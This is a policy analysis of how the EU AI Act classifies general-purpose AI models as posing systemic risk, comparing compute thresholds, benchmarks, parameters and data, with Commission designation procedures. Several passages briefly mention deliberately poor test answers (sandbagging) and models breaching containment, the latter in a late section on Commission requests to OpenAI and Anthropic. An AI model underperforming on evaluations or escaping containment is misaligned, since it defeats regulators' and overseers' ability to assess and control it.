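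To limit costs, every model would first take inexpensive capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a minimum score, raised concerns or were intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would take the full safety tests. This first stage has no quick test for cyber or CBRN capabilities, so it could miss a model with modest general scores but unusual knowledge of biology. Adding a short test in each area would reduce that risk.

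Safety benchmarks aren't yet ready to decide a model's classification. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some safety benchmarks mainly measure how well a model resists harmful requests. On one of these, AI Luminate, many models fail more than 10% of the time. Such a result reflects a model's safeguards more than its capabilities. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a poor safety result alone would be a weak legal basis for classifying a model with modest capabilities as posing systemic risk.

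### Why benchmarks can't trigger early notification

The duty to notify the Commission can arise before there is a finished model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that it arise when the developer commits resources to pre-training, which is too early for a benchmark result to trigger it.

A provider that contests the presumption at this stage can offer only forecast scores for the finished model. It can test versions saved during training, but these haven't had the later training that can greatly improve reasoning. The Commission should therefore treat the forecast as provisional and ask for test results when the model is ready.

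Benchmark results may be the first clear warning about a highly capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office might not see them until the model is released. If it relied on benchmarks alone, the Office would have little or no time to act before the model reached the public.

### What a score must come with

The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) lists conditions for a trustworthy benchmark, including good documentation, clearly defined tasks and scoring, protection against gaming, and regular updates. Before an individual score can support a classification, it should also come with:

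- the exact versions of the model and benchmark, the test date, and the number of model versions tested;
- the prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts allowed;
- the share of empty or unfinished answers, and the score at a higher token limit;
- results from repeated runs, with a margin of error;
- results on hidden or newly written questions;
- the tester's name, the model's full answers and the scoring program, so that the AI Office can check the result;
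- the reference model's score under the same conditions;
- separate results for areas of serious concern, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

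## The four measures applied to the same models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 make a good test case because their developers published parameter and token counts, and Hobbhahn and colleagues ran both models on the same benchmarks. The table also includes OpenAI's o3-mini, which has the highest combined benchmark score in that study, and two models from 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Combined benchmark score |
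|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 405 billion | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight, 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 14.8 trillion | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1.83 |
| o3-mini (closed, 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight, 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Not tested |
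| GPT-6 Astra (closed, 2026) | Undisclosed | Over 10 trillion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not tested |

The compute threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, and the benchmark bar in the study's example is GPT-4o's score of 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold but below the benchmark bar, and the reverse is true of DeepSeek-V3. A regulator would therefore classify each model differently depending on which test it used.

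Parameter counts and dataset sizes don't settle the disagreement. The two models' token counts differ by only about 5%, and DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters but far fewer active ones.

### Why compute and benchmarks disagree

Most of the difference in benchmark score comes from two of the four tests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 19 points higher than Llama on the science questions of GPQA-diamond and 21 points higher on the mathematics problems of MATH-level-5. With the weights in the scoring formula, these two leads contribute:

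(3.27 × 0.192) + (2.30 × 0.210) ≈ 1.11

The total gap between the models is 1.30, so science and mathematics account for about 85% of it. DeepSeek-V3 led by only 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.5 on HumanEval. On those two tests alone, its lead over GPT-4o would have shrunk from 0.83 to 0.04, which is too small to support a classification.

Random error probably does not explain the disagreement. If every benchmark result had a random error of 2.5 points, Llama would overtake GPT-4o about once in 200 tests. With errors of 5 points, it would do so about once in ten.

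The choice of reference model matters more. The compute and benchmark tests give opposite results for both Llama and DeepSeek-V3 only if the benchmark threshold is between 0.52 and 1.83. If the threshold were o1-preview's score of 2.79, neither model would meet it, and the two tests would give different results only for Llama.

The benchmark data date from February 2025, seven months after Meta released Llama. Twelve models in the study scored higher than Llama, but ten of them came out after it, so Llama was closer to the frontier at its release than in February 2025. Its position relative to the best models began to fall within months, even though its training compute will always be above 10^25 FLOP.

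DeepSeek-V3's result is harder to reconcile with the compute threshold, since DeepSeek used about a twelfth of Llama's training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Differences in method can plausibly make up for a twelvefold gap, especially when one developer also has a more efficient architecture.

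### Timing, checking and cost

The measures become available at different times, and a regulator can check some better than others. In the table, the ratings for correlation with risk come from Heim and Koessler, and the times before training come from Erben and colleagues.

| | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the provider knows the result | Roughly, 3 to 12 months before training | Roughly, 1 to 3 months before training | With high confidence, up to 2 weeks before training | After training, which typically takes 2 to 6 months |
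| Who can check it | Anyone, if the weights are public | Few people outside the company | The AI Office, or a cloud company with usage records | Anyone with access to the model |
| Cost of measuring it | Very low | Low for size, high for quality | Low | Up to about $1,000 and three working days per benchmark |
| A way to manipulate it | Remove parameters that contribute little | Change how tokens are counted | Train on a stronger model's outputs | Give poor answers on purpose |
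| Correlation with risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Why it becomes outdated | Small models improve | Filtering and synthetic data improve | Training becomes more efficient | Models reach the ceiling, or the questions leak |

Heim and Koessler call their ranking a first pass, and it consists of their own judgements, not measurements. They prefer compute, although it doesn't rank first on correlation with risk, because it also does well on ease of measurement, resistance to manipulation and external checking, and because developers can estimate it before training. Heim also co-wrote the later study with Erben, so the two papers' similar conclusions aren't independent support.

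Heim and Koessler rate parameter count highly for how easily outsiders can check it, but that rating is correct only for open-weight models.

Heim and Koessler also rate compute as hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods will get a less capable model. That argument depends on the methods staying the same. They describe efficiency gains as natural progress rather than deliberate avoidance, but the distinction is of little help to a regulator, because a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold whatever its developer intended.

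The rating for updates looks wrong. The paper's table gives both compute and capability tests a medium need for updating, but its text describes compute as durable and benchmarks as quick to become outdated. Later developments fit the text better. A growing number of models exceed the 10^25 threshold, but a regulator can still calculate whether a model does. All four benchmarks in the comparison of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were of little use for distinguishing leading models by late 2026.

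Running benchmarks takes little time and money compared with training a model, but more than calculating its training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested using six benchmarks and limiting each to $1,000 and three working days, so a full set could take 18 working days per model. Testing the 201 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025 could take one person about 3,600 working days, or some 16 years. Testing the 33 models it placed above 10^25 FLOP would take less than three years. These are upper limits, and stopping early with weak models would reduce them, but a regulator might still want to use a quicker measure first.

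### What developers disclose

For closed models, parameter counts and dataset sizes are mostly no more open than training compute, which developers often treat as a trade secret. Developers may consider the details of a model's architecture and dataset more sensitive than its use of hardware, according to Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

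In 2026, the providers of leading closed models still don't publish parameter counts, and their public summaries give only a broad size band for the training data. The Act requires these summaries but doesn't require providers to publish parameter counts or compute, so more is now public about data size than about the other two. The bands are too wide to be of much use alone, though.

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and DeepSeek also published token counts for V3 and V4-Pro. When a model's active parameter count and training token count are both public, anyone can multiply them to estimate compute. The two measures together are therefore no more publicly available than the compute figure they would replace. Parameter count alone can be, as when a developer publishes a model's weights but not its token count.

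Erben and colleagues recommend parts of Meta's detailed paper on Llama 3 as an example of the technical documentation a regulator should receive, but note that these parts lack complete information about the training dataset.

Benchmark results are the exception to this secrecy because outsiders can measure them. Hobbhahn and colleagues could test o3-mini through OpenAI's paid service without knowing its size, data or compute. An outsider who wants to judge whether a closed model is among the most advanced therefore usually has to start with benchmarks.

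The AI Office can request all these figures from the provider, so the more important difference is how well it can verify them. It can verify compute best, because cloud companies keep their own records of compute use.

### Using the measures to check one another

Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, just under the threshold. Its technical documentation lists 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The AI Office can compare the figures:

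6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The documentation implies that the model is above the threshold, so the provider has to explain the difference. The public summary alone wouldn't have revealed this difference, because its top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, which implies at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is consistent with the declaration.

Benchmark results can also be used to check the compute a provider reports. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the provider may have left some compute out. DeepSeek-V3 would meet this criterion because it outscored a model trained with about twelve times as much compute.

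It also shows how such a check can mislead. A regulator that inferred compute from the benchmark score would have placed DeepSeek-V3 above Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times DeepSeek's figure. If the regulator applied Erben and colleagues' tenfold test for non-compliance to that gap, it would wrongly suspect DeepSeek, whose reported chip-hours fit the lower figure. An unusually good score should therefore lead to questions, not a finding. Each possible explanation calls for different evidence:

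- **Undeclared compute:** records of chip use and energy consumption.
- **More efficient training:** the provider's experiments comparing its new methods with older ones.
- **Training on a stronger model's outputs:** the name of that model and the share of the data it generated.
- **Leaked test questions:** results on hidden or newly written questions.

When a model scores higher on benchmarks than its training compute would suggest, the reason matters for classifying the model as well as for judging the provider's honesty. If the model was trained efficiently or on a stronger model's outputs, its compute understates its capability. If benchmark questions leaked into its training data, the benchmark score is misleading.

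Unexpectedly poor results deserve the same attention. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so R1's cumulative compute can't be lower than V3's. Yet R1 scored far lower than V3 in a faulty test, and comparing their compute would have been enough to cast doubt on that result.

Erben and colleagues describe a proposal to have providers predict a model's test results from early evaluations, so that the AI Office can see how well providers understand their own models. If the finished model does much better than its provider predicted, the AI Office should give that provider's next forecast less weight.

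### Training cost as another proxy

A regulator could also set a threshold for training cost. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. At that price, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $27 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 about $2.3 million, so a cost threshold would classify both models the same way as a compute threshold.

The cost figure for DeepSeek-V3 shows how uncertain such conversions are. Heim and Koessler, who also use the $7 million figure, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training come to $4.8 million, twice the estimate from FLOP. The estimate is lower because the $7 million figure is based on each chip doing about twice as many operations per second as DeepSeek achieved.

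Both figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. A legal threshold would need rules on whether to include these, and the same training run could cost different companies different amounts.

A fixed cost threshold would also correspond to more compute as computing became cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of a given amount of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. After three years, $7 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This increase would be far too slow to keep up with frontier models, whose training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Cost is more useful as a rough check on a declared compute figure than as a separate threshold.

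### Which measure should decide?

A regulator could combine compute and benchmarks in several ways. With GPT-4o as the reference, the results for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 would be:

| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | In the class | Out |
| Benchmarks alone | Out | In the class |
| Compute first, then benchmarks | Out | Out |
| Either compute or benchmarks | In the class | In the class |

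Heim and Koessler argue that compute, a crude but cheap measure, should serve as a first filter that triggers light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Under their proposal, more accurate but expensive evaluations would then determine which safeguards the provider needs. The two compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

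The argument is strong on cost and timing because the regulator can identify likely candidates before training and avoid testing hundreds of weak models. But a filter can also exclude models that should be tested. If the regulator tested only models above 10^25 FLOP, it would test Llama and find that it fell short, but never test DeepSeek-V3, which is below that threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. The regulator therefore needs a second way to identify models that the filter misses.

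Heim and Koessler consider the AI Act's use of compute largely consistent with their proposal. But the Act goes further than a light first filter, because its presumption brings all the extra duties at once and is hard to overturn. They would allow some precautionary safeguards at this stage, provided the company could drop them if evaluations showed they were unnecessary.

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It doesn't want the rules to rely fully on benchmarks yet, because benchmarks change too often and lack standard methods.

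Microsoft doesn't specify who would choose between compute and benchmarks. If the provider could choose, Meta would prefer benchmarks for Llama and DeepSeek would prefer compute for V3, so neither model would be classified as having systemic risk. An optional benchmark test would be safer if the AI Office could also require it for models below the compute threshold that looked unusually capable.

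Microsoft's proposal for modified models has a similar weakness. A draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would have let providers skip some safety work on a modified version of an already assessed model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on all advanced general benchmarks. Microsoft wanted to require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long texts, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. A modified model could then improve in two of them, such as autonomy and software engineering, and still meet this condition. Those two abilities are especially relevant to cyberattacks. Microsoft sensibly argued that no single benchmark should decide the matter, but the Office could address that concern by using several benchmarks within each category.

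In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the law shouldn't favour one way of building AI over another. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that provided support or input, but the views are the researchers' own.

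They object that a compute threshold treats scale as the source of risk, while developers are finding other ways to improve models. A small model distilled from a large one may inherit much of its risk and still fall below the threshold. The threshold also encourages companies and officials to spend time counting operations instead of examining what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 supports the first point, at least when compared with GPT-4o.

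Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple, technology-neutral alternative that is harder to manipulate. User numbers indicate how many people a faulty model could affect, and Annex XIII already includes them. But they are a poor substitute for compute in identifying the most advanced models, because a popular model can be mediocre and a new one has no users before its release. Meta and DeepSeek also can't count everyone who runs a downloaded copy of their models. Heim and Koessler add that user numbers may be of little use in assessing the risk that someone steals a model before release.

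Meyers and colleagues expect the AI Office to assess models more directly in the longer term, as it gains experience. They think this will be feasible because few companies are likely to have models that pose systemic risk. But one company can have many models, and each needs its own classification. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007. The AI Office could realistically assess every model directly if there were about 25, but this would be very difficult if there were about 2,000.

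Meyers and colleagues ask the AI Office to reconsider the compute thresholds, but acknowledge that the 10^25 figure helped get the rules working without long disputes over the other criteria. Direct assessment could eventually replace that threshold for finished models, but the Office would still need an estimate based on the provider's plans before training begins.

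## Designation by decision of the Commission

The Commission might need to individually designate models like DeepSeek-V3, which fell below the compute threshold but beat GPT-4o on benchmarks.

The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of designation. Under Article 52(4), it designates a model on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII, and the extra duties start when it informs the provider of its decision. Under Article 52(1), it designates a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for notification, which can be before the decision, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying.

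### What can start a designation

The Commission can act on its own initiative, and the Act doesn't limit what may prompt it to do so. A published benchmark ranking or a tip from an employee could be enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists three channels that the AI Office has opened: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

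The scientific panel can also prompt a designation by issuing a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the first ground, although the second is more obviously about classification. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can treat any alert as a reason to act on its own initiative.

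*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's procedure. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or close the alert. It can ask for more information, and it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it investigates.

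Members can prepare an alert at any time, but the regulation provides for payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an alert on a member's own initiative appears to be unpaid. That could discourage alerts about less prominent models, which take more effort to investigate.

The European Commission lists compute measurement and capability evaluation among the panel members' areas of expertise. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the benchmark proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the one for testing generality.

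### Requests for information and evaluations

The Commission can request documents from the provider under Article 91. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing. The panel can't question a provider directly, but a member acting as rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to arrange a request if a third of the panel, or 20 members, back it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

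If documents aren't enough to settle the matter, the Commission can test the model. Article 92 allows this to check whether a provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks from a model already classified as posing them. Neither purpose clearly covers a model that the Commission is still considering for designation. The legal basis is clearer after an alert, because Article 90 then lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter".

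The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out what access the Commission can demand for an evaluation. The Commission can ask for much more than the customer interface, including the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds for the model's responses, and the provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test.

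These powers address two of the weaknesses of benchmark testing. The Commission can make a provider switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't see the hidden test questions. It can also use its own tools and generous token limits when it runs the model, instead of accepting the provider's conditions.

The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

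### Hearing, decision and reassessment

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual decision that would adversely affect them. The guidelines apply this right to providers who contest the presumption. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft of its decision. The provider can also see the Commission's file, except for other parties' confidential information. The guidelines don't describe a hearing for designations, but the same right should apply.

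The regulation of July 2026 sets detailed rules on hearings only for fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. Designations have no equivalent minimum period, but the Commission could reduce the risk of a successful court challenge by allowing at least 21 days for them too.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to designate a model. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest, and again six months after each decision to maintain it. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the designation.

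When a provider asks for a designation to be reassessed, the European Commission can accept only "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since its decision. The release of far more capable models would qualify. A claim that the original tests were faulty probably wouldn't, since the fault existed at the time of the decision. A provider with that complaint should instead ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months.

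### When a provider contests the presumption

Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to show that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The first argument is more promising, because the guidelines rule out safeguards as grounds for the second and give no example of grounds that would succeed.

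The main evidence is benchmark results, either measured or forecast. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, which predicts a large model's scores from those of smaller models trained in the same way. Besides parameter and training-example counts, the European Commission recommends describing the model's architecture, data processing, training techniques, types of input and output, expected use of tools, and context length (how much text it can take in at once). The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a result close to the frontier is not enough.

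Suppose two models score 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, midway between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the leading models score around 170. One was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 3 × 10^26. The first provider has a good case, since its model is barely above the threshold and far behind the leading models. Because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, the second provider has to explain why 25 times as much compute produced no better result. It would need to show that the test was not faulty or deliberately poor, for instance by letting the AI Office repeat it.

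The two procedures differ in who bears the burden and what happens in the meantime:

| | Designation (Article 52(4)) | Contesting the presumption (Article 52(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must make the case | The Commission | The provider |
| What it must show | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | That the presumption is manifestly doubtful, or that the model poses no systemic risk |
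| Extra duties during the procedure | Don't apply yet | Apply throughout |
| If the case succeeds | Extra duties start when the provider is informed | Extra duties end when the provider is informed |
| Later changes | The provider can request reassessment after six months | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially |

If a provider successfully contests its model's classification but later improves the model, for example with reinforcement learning, it may have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

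Article 52 gives providers no express way to have a model removed from the class if it entered through the presumption, even if the model is now outdated. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B may be close to the frontier when its provider notifies the Commission and far behind two years later. The provider can present arguments only with the notification, and the right to request reassessment covers only models designated under Article 52(4). The provider can still send the Commission new benchmark results, but Article 52 sets no timetable for a reply.

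### Weighing the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission must consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII, but a model doesn't have to meet any particular number of them. In comments on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but it evidently doesn't plan to designate models by counting how many criteria they meet.

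The Act calls for an overall assessment, and the natural approach is to consider how much each criterion supports the finding the Commission has to make. Good benchmark results are direct evidence of capability. Parameter count, dataset and training compute mostly help explain those results or cast doubt on them. A small model's high score is more credible if the provider trained the model on a stronger model's outputs. If a model has a trillion parameters but mediocre scores, its parameter count is a poor basis for designation, because it evidently hasn't produced frontier capabilities.

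Reach is different because it concerns impact. Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model for an *impact* equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. On that wording, the Commission could designate a model with 15,000 such users even if its benchmark scores were average and it was well behind the frontier.

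The provider could make a serious argument that popularity alone can't create systemic risk, because Article 3(65) defines that risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model's capabilities were already near the frontier and it used reach as supporting evidence. It would also need to show what harm could spread through so many businesses, since a large customer base is not itself a harm.

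### A frontier model at half the threshold

Consider a hypothetical language model with 900 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, trained on 21 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (21 × 10^12) ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's developer reports a score of 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one point above GPT-6 Astra and four below Claude Fable 5.2. The model is clearly general-purpose, but it was trained with half the compute needed for the presumption, so its provider hasn't notified the Commission.

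The AI Office should check the compute first, because the amount determines which kind of designation is appropriate. The formula omits the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a model of the same size generated ten tokens for each one kept, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP once about 6.2 trillion of the kept tokens, or 30% of the dataset, were synthetic. The provider would then have breached its duty to notify, and the Commission could designate the model under Article 52(1) without relying on Annex XIII.

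If the total really is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission needs a file under Annex XIII:

| Criterion | What the Commission should obtain | What it finds in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total and active counts, with the dimensions of each layer | 900 billion and 40 billion, which fit the compute estimate |
| Data | Unique tokens, tokens seen in training, and the source of synthetic text | A public collection of solutions written by a stronger model, which helps explain the high scores |
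| Training compute | Estimates by both methods, with records of chip use | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so no presumption |
| Inputs and outputs | Supported formats and any special data, such as biological sequences | Text, code and images, with no special data |
| Benchmarks | The AI Office's own results for this model and the leading models, including autonomy and tool use | Level with GPT-6 Astra overall, and ahead in software engineering |
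| Reach | Registered business users in the EU and registered end-users | 3,000 businesses, so no presumption of market impact |

The designation would depend on the benchmark results. The developer's score of 170 justifies an investigation but is not enough on its own to support a decision. The AI Office should run hidden questions and agent tasks on this model and at least two leading models, with the same tools and token limits. If the model scored only 155 on the new questions, leaked questions would probably explain the original score, and the Commission should drop the case. A score of 168 would support designation, because Article 3(64) includes models that match the most advanced ones.

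The provider is most likely to object that its model used only half the threshold compute. This means the presumption does not apply, but the Commission can still designate the model. An objection that the model is strong only in coding would be more persuasive, so the file should include separate results for each area. The Commission could then explain whether it relied on overall capability or on a particular strength, such as one that would help in a cyberattack.

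A long delay between testing and the decision could also weaken the case for designation. If the AI Office tested the model in January and the Commission decided in September, several stronger models might have come out in between. The Commission should repeat the comparison shortly before it decides, at least with the newest leading model.

### Changing the thresholds and criteria

The European Commission can amend these rules by delegated act under two provisions. Under Article 51(3), it can change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It "shall" do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to act but considerable room to decide when. Under Article 52(4), it can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria.

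Recital 111, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. They may also reflect how many users a model could affect.

If a delegated act made a benchmark score near those of the leading models grounds for presuming high-impact capabilities, the provider in the hypothetical case would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and argue its own case. The Commission would no longer have to find the model and gather the evidence itself.

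Amendments to Annex XIII would help less with detection, but they could settle some practical questions. The Commission could specify that parameter counts must cover both total and active parameters, or that token counts must distinguish unique text from repeated text. It could probably also add figures. It is less clear whether "specifying and updating" allows it to remove a criterion.

The best-known proposal, from *Training Compute Thresholds*, is to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Based on available estimates, Grok-3 and Grok 4 would stay above the new threshold, while GPT-4.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

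Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare providers of older models a good deal of work, but it would make designation far more important. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, is probably above the current threshold but well below 10^26. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would have to notice such a model and show that it should be designated.

A tenfold increase in the threshold would also have only a short-lived effect. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the increase offsets about 17 months of growth, and 14 of those months had passed between the study's release in October 2025 and December 2026.

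The Commission has considered a change but doesn't appear to have made one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, presumably those in Annex XIII. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

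As of early December, no delegated act changing the threshold appears to be public. Because of the veto period, an act adopted now would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. Providers should therefore plan for a threshold of 10^25.

### Practice up to December 2026

No designation, qualified alert or contested classification appears to be public as of early December 2026. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but no list appears to be public either.

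A provider may still have contested its classification in private, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish notifications or the arguments that come with them. Without the list, outsiders also can't tell whether a provider near the threshold has notified the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't name the companies. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore already treat some models as having systemic risk, presumably because their providers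 notified it.

A later round of requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes questions about every case in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. Both companies' leading models are plainly at the frontier, so these requests don't show how the Commission would classify a borderline model.

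The AI Office's capacity for such work is hard to judge because the number of its evaluation staff does not appear to be public. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The panel took office only in June, most of its members have academic jobs, and in late November it was still working out the scope of its first projects. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

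A single designation should still be manageable. If each of six benchmarks takes at most three working days per model, the limit Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested, one person would need at most 54 working days to test the hypothetical model and two leading ones. Agent tests with very high token limits could take longer. Searching for such models among the hundreds below 10^25 FLOP would take far more work, so the AI Office will probably rely on public benchmark rankings and the panel's alerts to find candidates.
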